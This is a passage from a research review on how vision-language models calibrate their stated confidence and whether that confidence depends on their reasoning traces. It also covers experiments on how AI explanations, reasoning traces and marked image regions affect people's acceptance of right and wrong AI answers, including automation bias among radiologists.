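The harmonic mean of a visual confidence of 0.9 and a reasoning confidence of 0.3 is 0.45, while their ordinary average is 0.6. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower score, which makes sense because a good description can't make up for bad reasoning.

The researchers used reinforcement learning on 12,000 visual questions. Leaving out the weights and some details, the reward for each attempt was:

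reward = correct − (overall − correct)² − (visual − target)²

Here "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first squared term is the Brier score, which rewards a model for stating its true chance of success. If a model is right 70% of the time on some kind of question, its average penalty is 0.21 if it states 70% and 0.25 if it states 90%.

The second squared term needs a target for the visual confidence, and the training data don't include labels for whether a description is right. Xiao and colleagues estimate one from the model itself. They hide 80% of the image at random and measure how much the model's word probabilities change. A large change suggests that the description depends on the picture. They also measure entropy, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each word. The two go into a single score:

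visual certainty = log(change in probabilities) − log(entropy)

They then compare this score with those of other attempts in the same batch and convert it to a number between 0 and 1. A description of average certainty gets a target of about 0.5. They also increase the penalty on visually uncertain words in attempts that scored below average.

Across 13 benchmarks, the expected calibration error (ECE) of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL fell from 0.421 to 0.098, while its accuracy rose from 51.6% to 72.7%. By removing parts of the method, the researchers found that splitting the confidence into two scores barely lowered the ECE on its own (0.164, compared with 0.167 for a single score). Adding a target for the visual score lowered it much more. But a target based only on entropy worked as well (0.119) as one based only on dependence on the image (0.124), so the lower ECE doesn't show that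 the model had learned to use the image.

A model can score well on the first squared term just by basing its confidence on the type of question. The visual target should discourage this because it varies between attempts.

### Swapping, hiding and doubting the trace

Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, tested whether such a model's confidence depends on the trace it has written. They studied Qwen3-VL with 4 and 8 billion parameters, before and after VL-Calibration training. They also studied several other ways of getting confidence from a model. The traces were text, with no crops.

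One test replaced the description, the reasoning or the answer with an alternative and left the rest unchanged. It then measured how much this changed the model's probability distribution over the eleven possible confidence scores, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (completely different). The table shows how often the difference was 0.1 or less on four sets of visual maths problems.

| Part replaced | 4B model before training | After VL-Calibration |
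|---|---|---|
| Description | about 40% | 82–90% |
| Reasoning | 18–23% | 34–48% |
| Answer | 58–72% | 78–89% |

Training appeared to make the confidence less dependent on everything in the trace. The same result could also come from a model getting better at ignoring wording, because the researchers had asked for alternative descriptions that were still true to the image and led to the same answer. Confidence should stay the same when one correct description of a triangle replaces another. It should also stay the same when the reasoning is replaced, since the alternatives used a different method to reach the same answer.

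The answer row is more worrying because two different answers usually can't both be right. But some comparisons may have been between two wrong answers, and a good model would give low confidence to both.

In another test, Yang and colleagues blocked the part of the model that produces the confidence from reading some or all of the words in the trace, without deleting them. The question, the picture and the answer remained visible. Average confidence declined a little as they hid 25%, 50% and 75% of the words, then rose again when they hid all of them.

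The paper treats the rise as a sign that the model doesn't use its trace, but there may be a simpler explanation. A trace with three quarters of its words missing at random is hard to interpret, which might lower the model's confidence. With the whole trace hidden, the model has a picture, a question and an answer, which is an ordinary input.

The third test measured whether the model's confidence changed when it expressed doubt. Phrases such as "wait" or "let me recheck" appeared in 22.5% of the 4B model's traces before training and 57.2% afterwards. The researchers cut the trace just before each such phrase, and again at the end of the sentence, and asked for the model's confidence in the final answer at both points. Confidence changed by 0.02 or less in 78.5% of cases before training and 49.0% afterwards, with no overall tendency to fall. In one example, a model corrected itself repeatedly,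 reached a wrong answer and rated its confidence 9 out of 10.

Doubt doesn't always call for lower confidence in the final answer. If a model writes "wait, that's a 6" and changes its answer from 8 PM to 6 PM, its confidence in 6 PM should go up. So the lack of an overall fall may be reasonable. The small size of the changes is better evidence that the model's doubts mostly didn't affect its confidence, and on this measure VL-Calibration made confidence more responsive to doubt.

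### The two Trajectory-Grounding Scores

Yang and colleagues turned their tests into two numbers, which they call Trajectory-Grounding Scores, or TGS. Both use the model's expected confidence, μ, which averages the scores from 0 to 10 according to the probability that the model gives each:

μ = Σ (c / 10) × P(c), for c from 0 to 10

If the model gives a probability of 0.7 to a score of 9 and 0.3 to a score of 8, then μ is 0.63 + 0.24 = 0.87.

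TGS-self compares confidence with the trace visible and hidden:

TGS-self = average of [μ(trace visible) − μ(trace hidden)]

TGS-pair compares a good trace with a flawed one:

TGS-pair = average of [μ(good trace) − μ(flawed trace)]

To make the good traces, the researchers gave a larger model the right answer and had it write a description and reasoning that led to that answer. They made each flawed trace by changing an observation in the description, a step in the reasoning or the answer itself. The score averages the results for the three kinds of flaw. Both scores run from −1 to 1.

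These are the averages over ten benchmarks, with ECE and AUROC taken from Xiao and colleagues' own evaluation:

| Measure | 4B before | 4B after VL-Calibration | 8B before | 8B after VL-Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.432 | 0.116 | 0.402 | 0.081 |
| AUROC | 0.537 | 0.764 | 0.561 | 0.768 |
| TGS-self | 0.043 | −0.012 | 0.079 | −0.018 |
| TGS-pair | 0.059 | 0.053 | 0.084 | 0.065 |

For the 4B model, training cut the calibration error by almost three quarters, while TGS-self fell from slightly positive to slightly negative. Yang and colleagues interpret this as the model becoming better calibrated but less grounded. They call a negative score "anti-grounding" because hiding the trace makes the model more confident. The score did fall, but its final value of −0.012 is not statistically distinguishable from zero (95% confidence interval −0.037 to 0.013). The 8B model's score of −0.018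 is barely distinguishable from zero.

A deeper problem with TGS-self is that zero can be the right score, even for a model whose confidence depends heavily on the trace. Hiding the trace doesn't change the answers, so if 70% of them are right, a calibrated model should state 70% confidence on average whether the trace is visible or hidden. Suppose a model states 50% confidence in every answer without the trace, but 90% after a sound trace and 10% after a muddled one. If half the traces are of each kind, its average confidence is 50% either way, and TGS-self is 0.

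By the same reasoning, the positive score before training isn't a good sign. The untrained 4B model was badly overconfident, and reading its own trace made it about 4 points more confident on average. Losing that effect may have been part of the improvement. A better test would compare AUROC with the trace visible and hidden. If the trace helps the model recognise its errors, hiding it should make the model's confidence worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

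TGS-pair avoids this problem because the good trace should get the higher confidence. The scores are low. Even if the trained 4B model had responded to no flaw except changed answers, its score of 0.053 would mean that replacing a right answer with a wrong one lowered its confidence by only about 16 points, although it had just read reasoning that led to the right answer.

Some of the flaws were hard to notice. The edits to descriptions changed a median of 1.6% of the words, and when another model saw both versions side by side, it picked out the flawed one in 72% to 76% of pairs. Guessing would give 50%, so it perhaps recognised half of the flaws and guessed on the rest. But a model that recognised half of them, and cut its confidence from 90% to 10% when it did, would still score 0.4. Flaws are harder to recognise without the other version for comparison, but probably not hard enough to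 explain a score of 0.05.

With VL-Calibration, the 4B model's calibration error fell by three quarters, but the model got no better at telling good traces from flawed ones. The measure of this ability went from 0.059 to 0.053, a change too small to count as a decline.

The results were worse on GQA, a set of questions about everyday scenes, which are closer to the parking sign than geometry problems are. Training lowered TGS-pair on GQA from 0.107 to 0.050 for the 4B model and from 0.145 to 0.011 for the 8B model. The 4B model's ECE also got slightly worse, from 0.200 to 0.223, so its improvement in calibration didn't carry over either. This suggests that the model had learned how often it succeeds at the kinds of problems it trained on, which were mostly mathematical.

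### Whether confidence may rest on the image instead

Someone could object that confidence doesn't have to depend on the trace, because the model can still see the image when the researchers hide or alter its description. If the sign clearly reads 6 PM, a model that relies on the sign should stay confident in 6 PM even when the trace contains a false sentence about the digit. It would get a low TGS-pair for false descriptions even though its confidence was grounded in the evidence.

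This objection has some force for the untrained model, which states one confidence for the whole answer. It's weaker for VL-Calibration, whose visual score is meant to rate the description. If the description gives 8 where the image shows 6, that score should fall *because* the model can see the image. Yet Yang and colleagues found that false descriptions affected confidence less than false reasoning or false answers did, across the methods and model sizes they compared. The objection also doesn't apply to changed answers, since the image doesn't support a wrong answer.

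Xiao and colleagues provide some direct evidence that the trained model's confidence depends on having an image. They removed the images from a set of maths problems, which made the problems unanswerable. These are the average confidences:

| 4B model | With image | Without image | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.926 | 0.698 | 0.228 |
| Trained with a single confidence score | 0.937 | 0.532 | 0.405 |
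| VL-Calibration | 0.834 | 0.218 | 0.616 |

VL-Calibration clearly did best. The untrained model stated about 70% confidence when answering questions about a picture it didn't have. But a missing picture is easy to notice, especially if the question mentions a diagram. A model could learn to state low confidence whenever there is no image and still ignore what an image shows when there is one. A contrast set with a muddy version of the sign could reveal this, because only the detail that matters would change.

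The trained model's confidence may depend partly on the image and partly on the type of question, and the published tests can't separate the two. They suggest that it depends very little on the written trace. A user who reads a careful description followed by "90% sure" would be wrong to assume that the 90% reflects how accurate the description is.

Results might differ for crops. Yang and colleagues tested models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the traces only describe an image that the model can see the whole time. Small digits may be legible only in a crop, and then the full photograph couldn't justify high confidence on its own.

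## How written reasoning affects what people accept

Written reasoning that has little to do with a model's confidence can still help the person who reads it. If a model writes "the ban starts at 8 AM and lasts ten hours, so it ends at 8 PM", a reader can spot the bad arithmetic. But fluent reasoning can also make a wrong answer easier to believe. Several research groups have tested which effect is stronger. None of their experiments included crops or zooms, so the results apply only to the text of a trace.

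### Five ways to present an answer

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, ran an experiment much like the imaginary one with 200 answers. They gave each participant eight hard maths, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam, each with an AI answer. Four answers were right and four were wrong. The participants were high school graduates who knew enough science to follow an argument but mostly couldn't solve the problems. They earned $0.25 each time they correctly judged whether the AI was right.

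Each person was in one of five groups of about 25. The first group saw only the answers. The second also saw the full reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, the model that had produced them, and the third saw a summary of that reasoning. The fourth saw a different model's argument that the answer was right, and the fifth saw that model's arguments both for and against the answer.

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
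|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.1% |
| Full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.5% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| One-sided justification | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, acceptance of right answers rose by almost 15 points when people saw the full reasoning, while acceptance of wrong answers stayed the same. (Other figures in the paper imply a rise from about 53% to 55% for wrong answers, also a tiny change.) These people judged answers as well as those who saw arguments for and against. People who saw one-sided justifications accepted more right answers and slightly more wrong ones. The paper concludes that reasoning traces and one-sided justifications are persuasive but not informative. Its results partly support this for one-sided justifications, but not for full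 reasoning.

Palod and colleagues also measured "false trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong. They report that reasoning increased false trust, but in their table the rate is highest for the answer alone, at 47.3%, compared with 41.9% for the full reasoning. They suggest that the rate for the answer alone is high because people with limited knowledge couldn't judge an answer without any reasoning. If so, the reasoning seems to have helped these people.

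The experiment is too small to show whether the full reasoning improved people's judgment considerably or only persuaded them. Each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgments. If we treat these as independent, the effect of the full reasoning on acceptance of wrong answers could be anything from a fall of 14 points to a rise of 14. The rise for right answers was about 15 points larger than the change for wrong ones, but the 95% range for that difference runs from −4 to 34. The paper's regressions don't settle the question, because they compare each format with the two-sided arguments and never directly compare the full reasoning with the answer alone.

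People were poor judges of how much the explanations helped them. They rated the one-sided justifications the most helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of responses), although another model had written them afterwards. They rated the full reasoning helpful in only 56.5% of responses. When they did, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly.

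### Arguments for and against

With two-sided arguments, people accepted wrong answers 7 points less often than with the answer alone, and 11 points less often than with one-sided justifications. They also accepted right answers 7 points more often than with the answer alone. An informative format should have both effects. The summaries had them too, though more weakly, so the paper is wrong to call the two-sided format the only one that did.

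The statistical evidence is mixed. In the paper's regressions, people judged significantly better with two-sided arguments than with the answer alone (p = 0.032), and accepted significantly fewer wrong answers than with one-sided justifications (p = 0.017). In its simpler comparisons, the ranges for both effects include zero; the improvement over the answer alone was 7.3 points, with a range from −2.6 to 17.0.

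The arguments against an answer may mainly remind people that it could be wrong. In the paper's example, the AI answers a calculus problem correctly, and the case against its answer lists mistakes someone *might* make, such as getting the sign of an integral wrong, without identifying any in the solution. A general warning like this should make people more reluctant to accept right answers as well. Acceptance of right answers did fall, by 6 points compared with one-sided justifications, while acceptance of wrong ones fell by 11. The net gain in correct judgments was only 2.4 points, which could easily be due to chance.

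A more specific doubt would probably be more useful than "this could be wrong," which applies to every answer. In a parking trace, "this could be an 8, because the upper right of the digit is blurred" gives the user something to check.

### Length and tone

People can also judge an explanation by how long it is or how sure it sounds. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024), 301 people read answers with explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o and estimated the chance that each answer was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal probabilities, which the participants never saw.

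The models' probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. The participants' estimates did this less well, with an AUROC of 0.59 to 0.60, and were mostly too high on the multiple-choice questions. Like the vision model in Ferdous's test, these models contained information about their likely errors that didn't reach the user.

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words and its short ones 34. A third version had no explanation, only a sentence such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. The AUROC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the single sentence.

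The researchers also varied the wording, from "I am not sure" to "I am sure", and people's estimates rose as the wording became more confident. The wording in the experiment was unrelated to the model's internal confidence. When they kept only the responses where the wording matched that confidence, people's estimates became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

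The answers that people chose did not improve. On the multiple-choice questions, participants picked the model's answer 82% of the time. When they picked a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right in 39% of those cases. People can doubt an answer without knowing the right one. A driver who doubts the parking answer can check the sign, but these participants had nothing to consult.

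A confident tone can also discourage people from reporting errors in the reasoning. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people an image and a short text about a moral situation, with a model's reasoning and its verdict on whether the behavior was acceptable. The researchers planted an error in most of the reasoning and adjusted its tone with words such as "might" or "definitely". People reported an error in 50.4% of cases with a hedged tone, 47.0% with a neutral tone and 40.5% with a confident tone. Their agreement with the verdict and their trust in the model hardly changed.

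Park and colleagues take this to mean that confident language makes people scrutinize reasoning less. But the percentages seem to include reasoning with no planted error, because they average about 46%, which is close to the average for all the reasoning and well below the 58% for reasoning with errors. A confident tone might therefore make people less likely to report any error, real or imagined, without making them worse at telling good reasoning from bad. But the effect was largest for reasoning with a missing step, so at least some of the unreported errors were real.

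### Errors that people notice

The kind of error mattered much more than the tone:

| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Average trust in the model, from 1 to 7 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |

About 60% of people missed an omission in the reasoning, even though they were asked directly whether it contained an error. People who missed an error of any kind trusted the model almost as much as those who saw sound reasoning (3.12 compared with 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99). Some of this difference may exist because people who already disliked the verdict looked harder for a mistake.

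Omissions are hard to notice because there is nothing on the page to object to. A parking trace that includes a reading of 6 but leaves out two earlier readings of 8 has this error. Omissions were also the most common error that an AI judge found in the ordinary reasoning of six vision-language models, though some of the omitted steps may have seemed too obvious to state. The study measured whether people noticed bad reasoning, not whether they accepted wrong answers.

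In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) directly measured whether people accepted an AI's answers. They gave 308 people difficult factual questions with two possible answers, along with an AI answer that was right half the time. Some AI answers came with an explanation, some with links to sources, and some with both. The last column gives the number of correct decisions per 100 right and 100 wrong AI answers.

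| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct decisions, of 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 89 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 95 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 105 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 103 |

The researchers had chosen questions on which intuition misleads, so people who saw only the answer accepted more wrong answers than right ones. Explanations raised acceptance of both. The increase was larger for right answers, but the difference wasn't reliable, so the explanations seem mainly persuasive. They also made people less curious. People wanted to ask a follow-up question for 65% of the wrong answers shown without an explanation or sources, but for 28% of those shown with an explanation.

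Sources led people to accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened a link. When the AI was wrong, people who opened a link still gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't open them. The people who opened links may have been more careful already. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which isn't always the case in practice.

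Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One claimed that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. Without any explanation, the rate was about 73%. (These figures combine answers with and without sources.)

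A consistent explanation therefore raised acceptance of wrong answers by about 10 points, while a contradictory one lowered it by 3 or 4. At those rates, roughly three quarters of the wrong explanations would have to contradict themselves before explanations stopped increasing overreliance. The estimate is rough because it rests on three questions that may have been unusual in other ways.

### Radiologists and step-by-step reasoning

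The best evidence for showing reasoning comes from a study of radiologists. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 radiologists 20 patient cases each. Every case had a short description and at least one scan. One group worked without AI. The other three groups each received a different form of advice from a 2024 version of GPT-4: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a comment on each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

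Radiologists who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those who saw only its answer. Spitzer and colleagues credit the reasoning with helping doctors recognise and correct the AI's errors.

However, the accuracy of the AI's advice differed between groups, because asking GPT-4 for step-by-step reasoning also changed its diagnoses. It got 80% of the cases right with step-by-step reasoning and 75% with a bare answer. The table shows how often the doctors followed or overrode the advice. Where it gives a range, the two ends are the rates for advice with right and wrong explanations. For the ranked list, the advice is the first diagnosis.

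| Form of advice | AI right | Right advice followed | Wrong advice overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 75% | 81–90% | 69–75% |
| Ranked list | 65% | 75–88% | 20–37% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 70% |

The doctors overrode wrong advice about as often with a bare answer as with reasoning (about 72% and 70% of the time, weighting the rates by the number of cases they imply). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the reasoning exposed more errors. LMU Klinikum, the Munich hospital where several of the researchers work, warned in a press release (2026) that short answers and lists without elaboration can foster "misplaced confidence". The override rates support this warning for the lists, but not for the short answers.

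The same calculation shows that the entire 7.2-point gain came from diagnoses that matched right advice. These made up about 73.9% of all diagnoses in the group with reasoning and 66.7% in the group with bare answers. The group with reasoning had one more case with right advice, which explains roughly 4 of the 7 points, or somewhat less if the doctors would have solved that case anyway. The rest came from doctors following right advice slightly more often, at about 92% instead of 89%.

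Spitzer and colleagues checked in two ways whether the better advice explained the result, with different results. In a regression that controlled for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were right, doctors still did significantly better with reasoning than with a bare answer. But when they kept only the cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, doctors scored 94.0% with reasoning and 89.6% with a bare answer, which was not a significant difference. The researchers point out that this check leaves out cases where AI support mattered more. The groups were also small (23 and 24 doctors), and the 7-point advantage of reasoning over a bare answer was no longer statistically significant after adjusting for the doctors' experience and background (P = 0.081).

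The experiment shows that doctors did better with GPT-4 and its reasoning than on their own. It's much weaker evidence that reading the reasoning improved their judgment of the advice. GPT-4 alone did better than every group of doctors, so anything that persuaded them to follow its advice more often would have raised their average accuracy.

The findings on ranked lists can be reconciled with the benefit that Palod and colleagues found for two-sided arguments. Both formats mention other possibilities, but a list of alternatives needn't contain any argument against the first choice. In the paper's example, GPT-4 ranks metastatic cancer first, then gives a reason why each of the other four diagnoses is less likely, which further supports the first. Spitzer and colleagues add that a list of five may seem complete, so doctors may stop looking for a sixth.

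### Whether readers can check the reasoning

Reasoning may help people who can check it and persuade people who can't, which would reconcile these results. Radiologists know enough to find a flaw in a diagnosis, while most people can't tell whether a fluent paragraph about an obscure fact is true. If so, reasoning should help knowledgeable readers reject more wrong answers than they would without it.

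In the published results, the radiologists overrode wrong advice no more often when they saw reasoning. Subspecialists didn't gain more from reasoning either, even on cases in their own field. On those cases, they did 13.0 points better than unaided colleagues when they saw reasoning and 7.9 points better when they saw only an answer. That gap of about 5 points is no larger than the 7.2-point gap for all radiologists.

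Palod and colleagues found nearly the opposite pattern when they grouped judgments by how well people said they knew the problem. People who said they knew the answer immediately judged 80.0% of the AI's answers correctly when they saw the answer alone, but only 63.6% when they saw the full reasoning. For people who said they couldn't solve the problem, accuracy was 46.7% with the answer alone and 58.9% with the full reasoning. These groups were small, because each format had only about 200 judgments across three levels of knowledge. A plausible explanation is that someone who has already solved a problem only needs to compare answers, and may abandon a correct one after reading a long argument for a different one.

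In Steyvers and colleagues' study, people who rated their own expertise in a topic above 50% were no better at judging GPT-3.5's answers than people who rated it lower (AUROC 0.60 and 0.58, with no reliable difference). Few of them were real experts, however, so the result is weak evidence about radiologists. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI diagnostic aid helps novice MRI readers but experts not so much* describes another study, in which less experienced readers of brain scans gained the most accuracy from AI help. That study measured the overall benefit of AI, though, and beginners have more room to improve.

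A reader can check a claim only if the error is visible in the text or they have the evidence, so general expertise may be the wrong thing to measure. For example, anyone can compare 213 million with 430 million, but even an expert on parking law can't check "the last digit is a 6" without seeing the digit.

The radiologists in every group could see the scans. That may be why they overrode about 70% of wrong advice with or without reasoning, while people who saw bare wrong answers to factual questions rejected only about 22%. The two tasks are too different for a direct comparison, and the radiologists' training surely mattered too. An experiment could separate these causes by showing people the same right and wrong readings of signs with the model's reasoning, with the crop, with both or with neither. If only some participants could read the script on the signs, the results would also show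 how much the benefits of the reasoning and the crop depend on being able to check them.

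## How marked image regions and automated advice affect checking

A driver who sees a crop of the parking sign can compare the digit with the model's reading, but may not do so. The best evidence on whether people check comes from medicine, where AI systems have long put boxes, heatmaps and other marks on scans. A marked region is the closest thing to a displayed crop that researchers have tested on people. It shows the user where to look and suggests that the system analyzed the same area.

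### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to follow automated advice instead of checking the evidence oneself. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, reports that researchers first described it in aviation. A 2010 review by the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey describes two kinds of error that it causes in both experts and novices. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice despite available evidence against it, and errors of omission when they miss something because the system didn't point it out.

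If the model misreads the 6 as an 8 and the driver accepts "8 PM" without looking at the crop, the driver makes an error of commission. If the model reads the sign correctly but doesn't mention a second sign on the same post that bans parking on Tuesdays, a driver who relies on the model and parks there on a Tuesday makes an error of omission. Showing the crop could prevent the first error, but it might make the second more likely by drawing the driver's eye away from the rest of the post.

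Human advice may cause the same problem. Sánchez describes an experiment in which wrong advice lowered physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

### Wrong suggestions on mammograms

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment on errors of commission. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and gave each one a BI-RADS category, a standard score that helps determine a patient's next steps. The researchers chose a suggested category for every mammogram and presented the suggestions as an AI system's. The first ten were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

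| Radiologists | Number | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 11 | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 11 | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 5 | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got more than half of these cases wrong. They had practised for over 15 years on average, according to *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023), a press release from RSNA, the radiological society that published the study.

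The fall from 80% to 20% probably overstates the harm done by wrong advice. The radiologists had a suggestion for every mammogram, so the 80% is their accuracy with right advice, which is probably higher than their accuracy alone. If inexperienced radiologists would have got 60% right unaided, wrong advice took away 40 points, and the other 20 were the gain from right advice.

These rates imply that the inexperienced radiologists got about 62% of the 40 test mammograms right. They would have scored 70% by copying every suggestion, so they rejected some good advice while accepting much of the bad. They seem to have been unable to tell which suggestions to trust.

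Sánchez warns against applying these figures to hospitals, because 12 of the 40 suggestions were wrong, a far higher rate than in deployed systems, and the readings had no consequences for patients. The size of the effect also varies between experiments. In a study from Milan, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*.

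### Boxes on chest X-rays

The suggestions on the mammograms were categories, although the software could also display a heatmap. Another experiment with 220 physicians in the United States tested marked regions more directly. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI that was right six times and wrong twice. One group saw a box on the X-ray marking the area that supposedly led to the advice. The other group saw a typical X-ray of the suggested diagnosis for comparison.

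| | Boxes | Example X-ray |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnoses with right advice | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Correct diagnoses with wrong advice | 23.6% | 26.1% |
| Average time spent on right advice | 19.0 seconds | 22.7 seconds |
| Average time spent on wrong advice | 19.6 seconds | 23.5 seconds |

When the advice was right, boxes led to clearly better diagnoses than example X-rays did. The largest gain was for a rib fracture, which 64% of physicians diagnosed with a box and 46% with an example. This is probably because a small crack is easier to see with a box around it, while a picture of another patient's rib doesn't help much with finding it.

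The experiment doesn't show which kind of explanation was safer when the advice was wrong, because there were only 429 such diagnoses. If we treat them as independent, the effect of boxes on accuracy could have been anywhere from an 11-point drop to a 6-point rise.

The researchers also measured how quickly physicians agreed with the advice, and treated quick agreement as a sign of trust without checking. Boxes increased quick agreement with both right and wrong advice. For right advice, this could mean that the box made checking faster. That explanation is less plausible for wrong advice, because a successful check should have led to disagreement.

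No group received advice without an explanation, so the experiment can't show whether boxes make people accept more wrong answers than advice alone does. In the terms used for crops, it shows only that boxes were more persuasive than example X-rays, and we don't know whether the boxes were informative.

The system also displayed a confidence between 65% and 94%, which the researchers had picked at random. When it was above 80%, they drew the box more tightly around the finding. The physicians therefore saw a number unrelated to whether the advice was right, alongside a box that seemed to support that number. When the advice was right, non-radiologists did better with boxes than with examples only if the displayed confidence was high, while radiologists did so only if it was low. The researchers suggest that a high number with a precise box is especially convincing to non-radiologists, though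 they didn't run this comparison for wrong advice.

### What people miss when nothing is marked

Errors of omission may be the bigger danger with marked regions. In Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), *Automation bias in action*, ten experienced readers from the British breast screening programme read 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with marks from a commercial system. The set included 14 cancers that the system had missed. The readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers unaided and 39% with the system's marks.

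Readers' average performance improved even when the marks were wrong. On 14 normal mammograms where the system had marked something harmless, the share that readers correctly judged normal rose from 21% to 39%.

The scores beside the marks may explain this. The system marked any region with a suspicion score of at least 10 out of 100. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram with marks scored 35, 35 and 10. Six of the ten readers had flagged something on it without AI, but only two did with the marks. A low score next to a suspicious-looking patch may have reassured the readers.

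It's also possible that the readers became less willing to raise an alarm in the second round for some other reason. This would make them miss more cancers and clear more normal mammograms, which is the pattern the study found. The results for cancers the system did mark could help separate these explanations, because readers who had become more lenient in general should have missed more of those too.

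False marks can mislead less experienced readers. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, on brain scans. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of the falsely marked scans as unremarkable when they read them without AI, but only 23% when they saw the AI's marks. That share fell from 60% to 47% for moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63% for very experienced readers. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings.

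Eye-tracking suggests why marks can both help and harm. Gommers, Verboom and colleagues, in *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), tracked the eye movements of 12 radiologists reading 150 mammograms. With AI support, the radiologists looked at cancers for longer (5.4 seconds instead of 4.4) and looked at less of the breast (9.5% of its area instead of 11.1%). They also distinguished better between women with and without cancer (AUROC of 0.97 instead of 0.93). Looking less at the rest of the image is efficient when the marks are in the right places, but it makes the reader more likely to miss a cancer that the system has missed.

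### Marks that reveal a bad reason

Developers often defend heatmaps as a way to expose faulty models. If a system diagnoses pneumonia from a patient's collarbone, the doctor should see the highlighted collarbone and ignore the diagnosis. In *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey, Shepard and colleagues (2023) tested this on clinicians in 13 US states, who read chest X-rays of patients with respiratory failure. About half of the clinicians saw heatmaps with the AI's predictions.

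The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a study of 457 clinicians, who got about 73% of diagnoses right without AI. A reasonably accurate model raised their accuracy by 2.9 points without heatmaps and by 4.4 points with them. The researchers also trained models to be biased. One of these predicted pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, and showing heatmaps did not restore the lost accuracy.

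These clinicians surely knew that pneumonia occurs in the lungs. But to use the heatmap as a warning, they also had to understand that the colours showed what the model had relied on, and then realise that this made the prediction worthless. Jabbour, the study's first author, says that clinicians need to understand both what an explanation communicates and the explanation itself.

*Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) reports an earlier experiment in which 1,058 people guessed people's ages from photographs of their faces, a task that needs no medical training. Most groups saw a model's guess first, and some also saw a map of the pixels that supposedly mattered. The guess always came from the same model, but the map varied. One map came from that model and focused on the face, another came from a flawed model that also relied on the background, and a third was random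 and highlighted areas away from the face.

| What people saw | Average error, in years | Rating of the explanation, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph only | 10.0 | |
| Model's guess | 8.4 | |
| Guess and its own map | 8.0 | 5.37 |
| Guess and flawed model's map | 8.5 | 5.05 |
| Guess and random map | 8.7 | 4.71 |
| Guess from an AI with a name and picture | 8.0 | |

The model's guess helped, but none of the maps reliably changed accuracy. People were as accurate with a name and a picture as with the genuine map. Chu and colleagues measured trust by how close people's answers were to the model's guess, and bad maps didn't significantly reduce that trust. The experiment can't rule out a moderate effect, since the data are consistent with random maps moving people's answers up to 1.5 years further from the model's.

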